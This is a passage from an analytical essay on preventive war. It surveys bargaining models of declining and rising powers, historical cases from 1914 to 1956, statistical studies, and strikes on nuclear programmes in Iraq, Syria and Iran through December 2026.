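Powell applied the same condition to preemption. A state that negotiates when it could strike first gives its opponent the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Prevention and preemption have different motives, but the bargain fails for a similar reason. Fearon doubted that an advantage in striking first often causes war by itself. He argued that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that someone would attack regardless of what diplomats agreed.

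Concessions can also shift power if the states are bargaining over a source of strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. Fearon later showed that such bargaining need not end in war if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. Powell found that bargaining could fail if a concession, such as a mountain pass, caused a large enough jump in power.

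Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find that the armaments cost more than a war to remove the threat. He cites a 1953 message in which Eisenhower feared that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Van Evera treats the same message as evidence of a closing window. The two readings are compatible but imply different remedies, since a cheaper way to deter the Soviet Union would have eased Eisenhower's worry about expense even if Soviet power had kept growing.

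### When the rising state can limit its own rise

The argument so far has treated B's rise as outside its control. That is fair for population growth, but governments choose to build fleets and weapons, and they can choose to stop. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, therefore asked why a rising state would not give up some of its future strength to avoid an attack.

In the first row of the table, B could limit its arms so that A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5. If B also gave A all of today's prize, A would have no reason to fight. B would get 0.45, compared with 0.35 from war. B could quickly break a promise to make modest demands, but it would need time to build a larger army. Chadefaux proved that if both states have full information and can bargain freely over the sources of their power, no shift in power is large or fast enough to cause a war.

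He gives several examples of states that bargained in this way:

- In the eighteenth century the French foreign minister, Choiseul, kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke a preventive attack.
- When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, Russia compensated it with Polish land.
- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers, at a time when the United States was on course to overtake Britain at sea. The signatories agreed to scrap ships that were already afloat or under construction.
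- In 1951 France and West Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which made it harder for either to rearm unnoticed.

These cases show that governments do negotiate over power, but not that war would have followed if the negotiations had failed. Chadefaux suspects that many more states quietly hold back to avoid alarming their rivals. That is plausible, but such restraint leaves little evidence and is hard to distinguish from a lack of ambition.

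He also identifies several obstacles to a bargain. A state cannot hand over its officers' experience or its scientists' knowledge. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, come only in large steps. If the rising state gives up too much, it will have to fear its rival's future demands instead.

Economic growth is even harder to bargain over, because it makes people richer as well as making the state stronger. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. He finds that war can break out in such cases if the two states are not equally patient. A declining state that cares about the future will demand large concessions now, and a rising state that cares mostly about the present will refuse them.

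### Arming in secret

Monteiro and another political scientist, Alexandre Debs, also separate chosen shifts in power from unchosen ones in an article that Monteiro summarises in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* They accept that large, rapid shifts caused by economic growth could be enough for a preventive war, but they think such shifts are rare. They think most large, rapid shifts come from military investment, and they find that these lead to war only when the rival is uncertain whether the state is investing.

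In the two-period example, if B does not arm, A's chance of winning stays at 0.8, and B can expect about 0.2 of the prize each day, or 0.4 in all. If B arms openly, A's chance is due to fall to 0.3, so A attacks at once and B gets only 0.35, minus what it spent on arms. The threat of preventive war therefore deters B from arming, and the two states stay at peace.

Secrecy makes arming tempting for B unless it is very expensive, because B gets 0.2 today and about 0.7 tomorrow if A notices nothing until then. A knows this but has to decide what to do without clear evidence. If A waits, it can expect a total of 1.6 if B is not arming and 1.1 if B is. War is worth 1.55 to A, so A does better to attack once it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that B is arming. If A correctly put the chance at 20 per cent, four out of five such attacks would hit a state that was not arming.

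Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to target states that are not arming. The threat of an effective war deters more states from arming, so a smaller share of the states still under suspicion are actually doing so. It also makes an attack worthwhile on weaker suspicion. In the example, if war cost A only 0.02, A would attack at any chance above 4 per cent that its rival was arming. They illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

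Their result also limits where Chadefaux's applies, because Chadefaux assumed that both sides know everything relevant. In practice, a treaty to limit arms reassures a declining state only if it can check that the rising state is complying. Inspections should help, especially when the rising state is in fact complying, but a weak state may not want inspections to show its rivals how weak it is. This brings back Fearon's problem of private information.

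### Can one number represent power?

Levy objected in 2011 that formal models such as Powell's do not distinguish between kinds of power. He thought nobody had explored whether declining states most fear a rival's existing forces, its economy, its population or a technological breakthrough.

Powell could reply that his models use the chance of winning a war, which already reflects every fleet, factory and railway that affects the outcome. This is a good defence of the logic, because if state A expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.8 to 0.3, it has the same reason to fight whatever causes the decline.

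Whether the two states can find a remedy depends heavily on why one of them is declining. A verified limit on the Russian army might have eased German fears in 1914, but a limit on the American fleet would not have given Japan the oil it lacked in 1941. A single figure for the chance of winning a war leaves out the cause of the decline, so it cannot show which concession would work or whether the rising state could make it.

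Levy's objection is strongest when both states think they are declining. In these models the two states' chances of winning add up to 1 and both governments agree on the figures, so they can expect one state's chance to fall only if they expect the other's to rise. The models therefore can't account for a case like 1870, when France and Prussia may both have feared decline. Fearon could explain such a disagreement by private information or misjudgement, but the war would then no longer result purely from a commitment problem.

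## What the historical cases and statistics show

The bargaining models show how a declining state's leaders could rationally choose war, but not whether any leaders actually reasoned that way. To find out, historians have to establish how a government expected its power to change, what its members said about this before the war, and what else they needed before they would fight.

### Germany in 1914

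German leaders feared Russia's future strength more than its current strength. They expected it to finish reforming its army and modernising its railways by 1917, and the better railways threatened the Schlieffen Plan. Under that plan, most of the German army would march west and defeat France within weeks, while a small force held the east until Russia had completed its slow mobilisation. If Russia could mobilise quickly, it might invade before the troops in France could move east. The political scientist Dong Sun Lee argues that this plan shaped both Germany's preventive motive and the opportunities for diplomacy with Russia.

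In 1912, when Moltke said that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better", Admiral von Müller wanted to send Russia or France an ultimatum that would start the war while making Germany appear to be in the right. Moltke later came to believe that the other side had to attack first, so the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was not alone when he insisted in July 1914 that Russia mobilise first. According to Levy, he was worried about both Britain's reaction and the Social Democrats' votes.

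Levy takes much of this evidence from the books of Fritz Fischer, who rejected the preventive reading and thought Germany had launched an unprovoked war of aggression. Fischer had good grounds to think that Germany's leaders wanted more than safety, but ambition alone does not explain when they fought. Germany had a much better chance of conquest in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan and was in revolution, yet its civilian leaders turned down demands for war. Germany went to war nine years later, when its chances were worse and its leaders expected them to deteriorate further. The comparison is not conclusive, because the dispute and some of the people in office had changed.

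Fear of disorder at home also played a part. The historian V. R. Berghahn, whom Levy quotes, described Germany's ruling elites as "increasingly haunted by the nightmare of impending internal chaos and external defeat". If both fears pushed the same people towards the same decision, historians may never be able to tell from the records which mattered more.

The preventive motive alone was not enough to cause war, since Moltke held the same view in 1912 and no war followed. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne, and Austria decided to punish Serbia. Germany then had an ally determined to fight and a dispute in which Russia might plausibly move first.

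Levy and Mulligan ask why Russia risked war in 1914, when a rising state should want to buy time and Russia needed only about three more years. Levy's 2011 article lists several possible answers: one side may have misread the trend, the two may have looked at different components of military power, or domestic politics may have dominated their assessments. The second is plausible, since German generals were counting the army that Russia would have in 1917, while Russian leaders may have thought that they and France were already strong enough. Russia had also given way in the crisis after Austria annexed Bosnia in October 1908, and giving way again would have meant leaving Serbia to Austria.

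Russia's mobilisation in July 1914 fits the bargaining models rather badly. In those models the rising state wants a deal but cannot make its promises believable. Russia might have gained time without promising anything about the future, by not mobilising. Bethmann Hollweg was relying on Russia to mobilise first. If it had not, Germany might have found another pretext, but it would have had a harder time presenting the war as defensive.

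### Britain and France in the 1930s

In March 1936 Britain and France had a chance to stop a rising Germany by force. The Versailles Treaty barred Germany from keeping troops west of the Rhine, or within 50 kilometres east of it, to give France a buffer. Hitler sent a fairly small force across the river anyway. In a 2019 talk at the Carnegie Council, Silverstone said that French leaders were willing to drive the force back if Britain gave them at least political support, and that Britain refused.

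France therefore had a real motive for preventive war, but would act on it only with its ally's approval. A government that sets this condition either doubts that it can win alone or fears the political consequences of trying.

Britain had less to fear from Germany in the short run than France did. Malia Du Mont, who interviewed Silverstone, suggested that British leaders could be cautious because Germany did not border Britain. Silverstone agreed that geography and history explained why France was more tempted to attack, but said that British documents also showed a more strategic worry. Ministers thought an attack would guarantee another great war, when they were far from sure that Hitler would start one himself.

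This differs from Ripsman and Levy's explanation, in which British leaders waited because they expected rearmament to restore their country's position. Both explanations predict restraint in 1936, so that crisis cannot be used to choose between them. The winter of 1938–39 is more informative. Silverstone describes a consensus forming in Britain by late 1938 that Germany was a threat Britain had to confront, but the aim was still to deter or contain Germany, or at least prepare to defend against it. Doubt about Hitler's intentions therefore cannot explain why Britain did not attack at that point, though either an expectation of growing stronger or an ordinary dread of war could.

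Silverstone's argument about legitimacy is harder to test. Leaders who dislike an option for several reasons tend to mention the most respectable one, and it was respectable to say that Germany should be left alone because an attack would be illegitimate. His argument would be stronger if ministers had raised legitimacy in private while believing that they would win and that time was against them.

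Silverstone looked at cases from the Peloponnesian War onwards and found that a preventive attack usually left the attacker with a more hostile rival that wanted revenge, even when it succeeded militarily. He knows of only two exceptions, one of which is Rome's complete destruction of Carthage. He thinks the many people who still call 1936 a missed opportunity to prevent the Second World War assume too much about what a victory would have achieved.

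Silverstone's verdict is harsher than that of Van Evera, who counted Japan's 1904 war among the successes. Silverstone judges a war by whether the attacker later faced hostility and violence in return, while Van Evera judges it by whether the attacker benefited from the war. Neither standard shows what the rival would have done if left alone, which is what the attacker most needed to know. Hitler turned out to want a war in any case, so the risk of provoking him looks small in hindsight, but British ministers had to decide without knowing that.

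### Japan in 1941

Japan is the main exception to the rule that weak states seldom attack stronger ones. In an essay published alongside Levy's 2011 article, Copeland argues that restrictive trade policies, which began with the Depression, threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed. Japanese leaders expected that if Japan stayed at peace, economic decline would lead to military decline and then insecurity, so they chose war as the lesser of two evils.

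This could make sense under the numbers used earlier to illustrate the preventive motive, where victory was worth 100, defeat 0, and war reduced either by 20. Suppose a weak state has a 0.3 chance of winning now and a 0.1 chance later, so war is worth 10 now and −10 later. If waiting could bring a peaceful settlement worth 60, the state should wait unless the chance of a later war exceeds about 71 per cent. If the best settlement it can get is worth only 5, war now is better however likely peace is. In that case the weak state attacks, even though it will probably lose, because it values the available peace so little.

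In the Carnegie Council talk, Silverstone describes Japan's plan to cripple the American fleet, seize Southeast Asia and the Dutch East Indies, and be firmly in place before the Americans could return. The plan did not require Japan to conquer the United States. For this limited purpose, Japan had a local advantage that its naval planners expected to lose by 1943 or 1944. The case still fits awkwardly with Copeland's general theory. He expects a declining state in a system of several great powers to start a major war only if it has a significant military lead, and Japan had one only in its own region.

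Silverstone also sees American policy before the attack as preventive. President Franklin Roosevelt feared that Japan would gain control of all of East Asia and threaten the Western Hemisphere from there. The United States therefore cut off Japan's oil and most of its steel, hoping to pressure Japan into pulling back. This policy aimed at prevention without force, but it left Japan with limited time to act, and each government's efforts to stop its own decline worsened the other's.

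But Japan had partly brought this decline on itself. The United States imposed the oil embargo after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Japan might have recovered its oil supply by withdrawing from some of the territory it had taken. Its leaders refused to withdraw, above all from China. Fear of decline explains well why they attacked in December 1941 rather than three years later, but their imperial ambitions are also needed to explain why they found every peaceful alternative intolerable.

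Scholars disagree about whether Japan's decision was rational. A note in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who rejected the conventional view that it was irrational. Sagan's position is easier to defend as a judgement about Japan's options than as a description of how its leaders deliberated. They apparently did not seriously discuss how the war would go, which suggests that they did not weigh war against peace carefully.

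### Israel in 1956

In 1955 Egypt bought Czechoslovak arms. Israel's leaders already expected another war, and the purchase gave them a reason to fight before the Egyptian army had learned to use its new weapons. In *Democracy and Preventive War*, Levy and Gochal (2001) used this case to test the claim that democracies do not wage preventive wars.

In public, the Israeli government gave a different reason for the war, citing "the mini-war which the Arab rulers have waged against us for eight years". According to *Israel's way to the 1956 war*, many scholars accepted this explanation and treated the campaign as the inevitable result of the border violence that had begun in 1949.

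The border violence was serious, but it had gone on for years without leading to a full war, so it does little to explain why one began in October 1956. The arms deal explains more, because it gave Israeli leaders a reason to think that waiting would leave Israel worse off. But the war came about a year after the deal, partly because Israel did not yet have partners. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, which gave Britain and France their own reasons to attack. Golani (2010), in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*, describes how closely the three countries' operations then followed one another. Israel attacked Egyptian forces in Sinai on 29 October, British and French aircraft joined in two days later, and their troops landed on the banks of the canal on 5 November.

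In this case, leaders with a preventive motive justified their war as a response to past attacks. This was sensible because a democratic public and foreign governments would find retaliation easier to accept. A researcher who relied on official speeches could therefore miss the preventive motive.

### Do democracies fight preventive wars?

In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Schweller claimed that no democracy had ever initiated a preventive war and that such wars were the preferred response of authoritarian leaders whose states were in decline. He found that democratic leaders accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on the challenger's type of regime. Britain's acceptance of American growth at the end of the nineteenth century would be an example of accommodation.

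He thought democratic opinion and institutions discouraged preventive war against strong opponents but not against weak ones. He also did not think that authoritarian states always attack. France under Napoleon III, for example, stood aside in 1866 while Prussia defeated Austria and began to unite Germany under its leadership.

There are several reasons why a democracy might hold back:

- Voters may refuse to support a war over a danger they cannot yet see. Brodie thought Americans would back bold action only in "great anger or great fright", and that a rival's growth was not frightening enough.
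- Elected leaders who lose a war are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office.
- Citizens may think that preventive war is wrong or that a democracy should not behave that way. The political theorist Hans Morgenthau called it "abhorrent to democratic public opinion".

Schweller quotes the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin on how voters can restrain a government. When Winston Churchill complained that Baldwin had been slow to rearm, Baldwin asked whether anyone thought "this pacific democracy" would have rallied to a call for rearmament. He said he could think of nothing more certain to lose him the election. If voters would not pay for weapons, they would hardly have supported an attack. But Baldwin was defending his record, so he had a reason to blame the voters.

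The Sinai War is the main historical evidence against Schweller's claim that no democracy has started a preventive war, since Israel was a democracy and Egypt was not a trivial opponent. How much it damages the claim depends on the definition of "preventive war". Levy thinks the label is misleading for Sinai because fear of decline was only one of the war's necessary conditions. By his strict standard, the case does not quite refute Schweller's claim, but it does undermine the idea behind it, because fear of decline helped move a democratic government to attack.

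Silverstone suggested that the 2003 invasion of Iraq would be the first preventive war by a democracy, which holds only if one leaves out Sinai. In a later Carnegie Council talk, he described the American-backed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba as preventive "in a way", because officials feared that Cuba would become a Soviet base. Cuba and Iraq were both far weaker than the United States, so neither case contradicts Schweller's narrower claim.

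American polls make it harder to believe that democratic citizens reject preventive war on principle. *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports a poll taken before the Iraq war in which 66 per cent of Americans preferred deterrence and 25 per cent preventive war. In November 2003, 76 per cent agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat. But when pollsters described a specific threat, support for preventive war rose sharply. Many people seem to hold the principle sincerely but set it aside when they are frightened.

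Presidents can encourage that fear. Silverstone thinks that in the American debates since the Cold War, presidents led public opinion rather than responding to it. Levy noted in his 2008 address that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear weapon as a main rationale for war in 1991 and especially in 2003. Whatever their real motives, they evidently expected a democratic public to accept a preventive argument.

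Levy replies to Schweller that "never" is too strong, but that democracies may well be less likely than other states to choose preventive war, which he had already called a reasonable hypothesis in 1987. A single counterexample would not refute this weaker claim, but a handful of cases is hardly enough to test it. If declining democracies attacked one time in five, a history containing ten such declines would still have about an 11 per cent chance of showing no attack. A record with no attacks would therefore be weak evidence of a rule unless democracies had faced this choice many times.

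### What the statistics show

In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) noted that preventive motives were prominent in theories of world politics but that nobody had carried out a general statistical study of them. He defined the motive so that he could apply it to pairs of states, counted how often it was present when wars were fought, and estimated how much it changed the probability of war. The motive was common but had no consistent effect on whether war broke out.

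This result is a problem for the view that decline is a major cause of war, though the measure may have missed a real effect. Levy had studies such as Lemke's in mind when he objected to merging indicators of power into one index. The best-known such index, from the Correlates of War project, averages a state's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. If a rival's share of military spending doubled from 10 to 20 per cent and nothing else changed, its score would rise by less than 2 percentage points, but a neighbouring government would notice a much larger change.

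An index of current capabilities also fits the four cases above poorly. In 1914 German leaders worried about railways that Russia had not yet finished. In 1941 Japan feared an oil shortage, which would not affect its energy consumption until it began. In 1955 Israel worried about a single arms shipment. In 1936 British leaders saw a rival gaining on them but expected to recover, so an index would show Britain declining when it had no strong reason to attack.

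Misclassifying which pairs of states had a preventive motive makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose that war breaks out in 3 per cent of pairs with the motive and 1 per cent of pairs without it, and that the two groups are equally large. If a researcher misclassifies 30 per cent of each group, the measured rates become 2.4 and 1.6 per cent. The researcher would find that the motive raises the risk of war by half, when it actually triples it. The version of the Correlates of War data that Schweller used contains only 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, and with so few wars, a difference of that size could easily fail to appear consistently.

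In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) tried to measure expectations more directly than earlier studies had. They pointed out that testing the theory requires knowing how leaders expected their power to change, but most data record only how much power states had. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that, in a pair of states, when one state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

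This is better evidence for the preventive motive than Lemke's study is against it, because the measure is closer to the concept. It also accounts for who starts the war, which matters in a theory about declining states. But a statistical forecast is only a substitute for what a cabinet believed. If leaders were more alarmed than the data justified, or had secret information about a new weapon, the model would not reflect it. The result also does not show whether leaders attacked from fear or because a rival about to grow stronger was still an easy target.

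Lemke's weak result may also reflect differences among the cases. Krainin, Ramsay and colleagues (2022), in *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, added a bond market to the bargaining model of war. In the earlier two-period example, state A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and A fights because war is worth 1.55 to it and peace at most 1.35. The rising state, B, can offer only today's prize. If B could borrow another 0.2, pass it to A and repay the loan tomorrow, A would have no reason to attack. At zero interest B would keep 0.45, more than the 0.35 it could expect from war. At an interest rate above 50 per cent, the loan would leave B worse off than fighting.

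Expensive credit should make preventive war more likely, even though it also makes war more expensive, because the rising state may be unable to afford to compensate its rival. Krainin and colleagues found evidence of this when they extended Lemke's study, using pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. If the preventive motive leads to war mainly when credit is expensive, a study that combines periods of cheap and expensive credit may find little effect. Krainin and colleagues' model also implies that an unlikely but extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a probable but modest one. Yearly totals are poorly suited to testing this because the shift that leaders feared may never have happened.

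### Why studying wars alone misleads

The cases of Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and Israel in 1956 are famous partly because they ended in war. The records of wars show leaders worrying about the future, but they may not show whether such worries make war more likely, because governments at peace worry too.

Two invented versions of history illustrate the problem. Each has 1,000 pairs of states and 20 wars, and leaders had a preventive motive in 8 of those wars.

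| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with a preventive motive | 8 | 8 |
| Wars without one | 12 | 12 |
| Peaceful pairs with a preventive motive | 392 | 92 |
| Peaceful pairs without one | 588 | 888 |
| Share of pairs with the motive that fought | 2% | 8% |
| Share of pairs without the motive that fought | 2% | 1.3% |

A historian who studied only the 20 wars would find the same evidence in both versions, even though the motive makes no difference in the first and makes war about six times as likely in the second. Lindley's estimate that 29 per cent of major wars were preemptive or preventive has the same limitation. It is some evidence of how wars begin, but almost none of how often a frightened government starts one.

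The cases can still show that leaders reasoned in the way Levy describes, which data on capabilities cannot. They can also show that the motive was not enough to cause war, as in Germany before 1914 and France in 1936. Lee deals with part of the selection problem by comparing 1914 with earlier shifts in power that ended peacefully, but with only a few comparisons, it is hard to know which difference mattered.

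Adding peaceful cases does not remove the bias completely, because the fear of preventive war also affects which shifts in power take place. Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *Known Unknowns* that the threat of attack can deter a state from arming openly. A data set then records neither a shift in power nor a war. The shifts in the data will include many that the rising state thought it could complete without being attacked. If those states usually judged their rivals correctly, researchers will find that rising powers are seldom attacked, even if the preventive motive is strong enough to keep other states from trying to rise.

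## Attacks on nuclear programmes from Iraq to Iran

A first nuclear weapon suddenly makes a state more powerful, even if its army and economy stay the same size, and this can alarm much stronger rivals. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, noted that Iraq could hardly challenge American power. American officials still feared that an Iraqi bomb would expose their troops and allies in the Gulf to a potent retaliatory strike. The United States could expect to win a later war, but with much heavier losses. For Levy, such a limited shift is enough for a preventive motive.

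A worried rival also has the option of a limited strike against a nuclear programme, which it does not have against a growing economy. The programme depends on a few buildings that take years to construct and that aircraft may be able to destroy in one night. Levy sets three conditions for such a strike: it would do enough damage, the target's response would be bearable, and rebuilding would take long enough to justify the risk. He adds that a limited strike can grow into a full war if the target fights back.

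### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli leaders expected to produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs. The reactor had not yet started up, and Israel's government argued that bombing it after start-up could spread radioactive material over the city. Israel timed the raid to precede the start-up, not to head off an expected Iraqi attack, so the raid was preventive.

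The raid met Levy's first two conditions. It wrecked the reactor, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. Israel faced mainly diplomatic censure. Jurists writing for the Israel Democracy Institute note that the UN Security Council treated the raid as an unlawful use of force.

Scholars disagree about the third condition. Iraq never replaced the reactor, and defenders of the raid argue that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid increased the danger. In her account, Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear capability without a firm commitment to build a weapon. After the raid, Saddam put far more money and staff into a secret effort to enrich uranium, which ended only with the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed.

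The raid probably closed the plutonium route and pushed Iraq towards one that was harder to find. Its defenders may overstate how soon Osirak would have produced a bomb, since French technicians worked there and international inspectors visited. The war with Iran gave Saddam another reason to want nuclear weapons, so critics may blame the raid for too much of what followed.

A strike can delay a programme and still leave the attacker worse off. Suppose the target could have a bomb in five years, but there is only a 40 per cent chance that its leaders will build one. A strike pushes the earliest date back to ten years from now but raises that chance to 80 per cent. The table shows the average number of years in which the attacker would face a nuclear-armed rival.

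| Years the attacker looks ahead | Without a strike | With a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 |

Leaders would order the strike if they looked ten years ahead but not if they looked twenty. Levy's three conditions cover retaliation and rebuilding but not the target's determination, which is the deciding factor here. The calculation is too pessimistic about the strike if something else may stop the programme during the delay it causes, as the Gulf War did in Iraq.

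Syria provides better evidence for limited strikes. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the east of the country that international inspectors later judged very likely to have been a reactor. President George W. Bush had declined an Israeli request to bomb it, partly because American intelligence agencies could not confirm that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel did not publicly admit the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to ignore it. He denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate.

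Syria does not appear to have tried again before civil war broke out in 2011. Israel could not have foreseen that war, so the length of the delay was partly luck. But Syria would have found it hard to start again even without the war, because it had relied on North Korean help and had little nuclear expertise of its own.

### When the United States did not strike

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, China or North Korea as each came closer to building nuclear weapons. Silverstone notes that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. An attack before the first Soviet test in August 1949 would also have been difficult. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948 and knew little about where the Soviet nuclear sites were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

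American intelligence agencies also overestimated the time available. In 1949 they thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government that makes this mistake can miss its window for a preventive attack without having decided against one.

Some Americans opposed preventive war because the future might turn out better than they feared. Silverstone quotes William Borden, who wrote in a widely read 1946 book, "Who knows what hopes the passage of time may bring to realization?"

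Officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered attacking China's nuclear sites and approached the Soviet Union about joint action, without success. In September 1964 Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Within eight years President Nixon had visited Beijing, and the two countries were cooperating against the Soviet Union. An attack in 1964 might have prevented this cooperation, although Johnson and his advisers could not have counted on it when they made their decision.

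In 1994 the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb the North Korean reactor site at Yongbyon. The defence secretary, William Perry, believed that the strike would succeed but might start a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. Diplomacy produced an agreement that October to freeze North Korea's plutonium programme. Leaders can judge an agreement, like a strike, by how much time it gains and what they give up or risk to gain it. This one held up the plutonium programme for about eight years without a war, but it collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

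The expected retaliation distinguishes these three cases from Iraq and Syria better than the strike's chance of success does, at least in 1994. But the potential attacker also differed. The United States was large, distant and able to deter a new nuclear power with its own arsenal, whereas Israeli leaders feared that a few bombs could destroy their country. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether restraint came from fear of retaliation or from confidence in deterrence.

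### Iraq in 2003

The Bush administration called its case against Iraq preemption, but it did not claim that Iraq would attack within days or weeks. Silverstone found that most supporters of the war in Congress accepted that the threat was vague, hard to prove and not immediate. Even so, 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House voted to authorise force. Opponents cited the lack of an imminent threat more often than any other reason.

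Supporters in Congress chiefly feared that Iraq might be linked to future terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. This fear fits Renshon's broader definition better than Levy's concept, since a terrorist attack would not require any change in the balance between the American and Iraqi armed forces. The worry that nuclear weapons would embolden Saddam to extend his influence over the Gulf is closer to Levy's idea of a rival using new strength to make demands.

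American investigators established after the invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Leaders could still have had a preventive motive, since that depends on what they believed. Gray defines a "precautionary war" as one that a state fights because it suspects that a threat might one day emerge. The term fits the thinking of officials who doubted that Iraq was close to a bomb but did not want to take the chance.

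It is harder to establish how much the preventive motive influenced the decision. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the nuclear team reported no evidence of a revived weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Leaders who feared only an Iraqi bomb had some reason to give the inspectors more time. Distrust of the inspectors was understandable, though, because inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the one reason everyone could agree on. This implies that they had several reasons and that the public case gave one of them extra weight.

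The timing also fits Levy's hypotheses poorly. Iraq's power did not rise sharply between 2000 and 2003, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders much less willing to tolerate dangers they had accepted before. Fear of the future probably contributed to the decision to invade, but that fear grew for reasons that had little to do with how fast Iraq was gaining strength.

Writing while American troops were still fighting in Iraq, Gray defended preventive war as an occasional option but recommended a raid over an invasion and occupation. He also thought intelligence needed only to be "good enough" to act on. This standard has a serious weakness, because many officials in 2003 believed their intelligence met it.

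### Iran from June 2025 to December 2026

Iran's enrichment programme was much larger than the programmes Israel had attacked in 1981 and 2007, and Iran could hit back. The following sequence draws on the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by the UN's nuclear inspectors, and on later news coverage:

- **12 June 2025:** The IAEA's board finds that Iran has breached its safeguards obligations.
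- **13–24 June 2025:** Israel attacks Iran, including several nuclear sites. On 22 June the United States bombs three of them. The IAEA withdraws its inspectors, and Iran suspends cooperation in July.
- **28 February 2026:** The United States and Israel attack again, two days after a round of indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva. The opening strikes kill Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, as ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) recounts.
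- **June 2026:** The United States and Iran sign a memorandum meant to end the war. Talks then stall, and the two sides continue to exchange strikes at a lower intensity.
- **October 2026:** The IAEA refers Iran to the Security Council, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026).
- **4 December 2026:** The war remains unsettled. President Donald Trump has said that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it has a new government, as CBS News' *Live Updates* of that day report.

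In June 2025 Israeli officials called the attack on Iran anticipatory self-defence and cited intelligence that Iran was weeks from nuclear breakout. The Jewish Independent summed up their reasoning as "act now or face a nuclear-armed Iran later", which is almost exactly better-now-than-later logic. "Breakout" usually means producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon takes longer, so a government can truthfully say that a rival is weeks from breakout even if the rival is still months from a bomb.

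Apart from its nuclear programme, Iran was not a rising power in most respects. During 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, and damaged Iran's air defences, and in December Assad's government in Syria fell. Israel could therefore attack in June 2025 at unusually low risk, and could expect Iran to repair its defences if Israel waited. Levy's theory concentrates on a rival's growth, but Iran's temporary weakness was a major reason for this window of opportunity.

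Fortune (2026) reported that Trump and other American officials variously described the attack of February 2026 as necessary to set back Iran's nuclear programme or to preempt a missile attack. Trump also said, "If we didn't hit within two weeks, they would've had a nuclear weapon," according to *Bogus claims of imminent threat from Iran*, a partisan Daily Kos blog post that disputes the claim. American intelligence estimated that Iran needed many months. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) found no evidence of an imminent threat from either programme.

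Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) describes a more unusual argument from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who called the threat imminent because Israel was about to strike Iran and Iran would probably respond by attacking American bases. If so, the United States was preempting retaliation for its own ally's attack. Rubio may have been right about how Iran would respond, but the danger depended on an Israeli decision that Washington might have tried to change.

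The second war also illustrates Levy's difficulty with the label "preventive war". *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) quotes Ed Carr of *The Economist*, who counted five American reasons for the war: the nuclear programme, the missiles, the regime's violence against its own people, a wish to change the regime and a reckoning with history. The regime's violence and the reckoning with history would be reasons even if Iran's power were not growing.

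Elected governments ordered all the attacks described here, in 1981, 2003, 2007, 2025 and 2026. This counts against extending Levy's hypothesis about democratic caution to limited strikes. It is less of a problem for Schweller's narrower claim about strong opponents.

### How far the attacks set Iran back

Published estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. Days after the American bombing of Iran in June 2025, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the bombing had set the nuclear programme back only a few months. Trump said it had "completely and fully obliterated" the programme.

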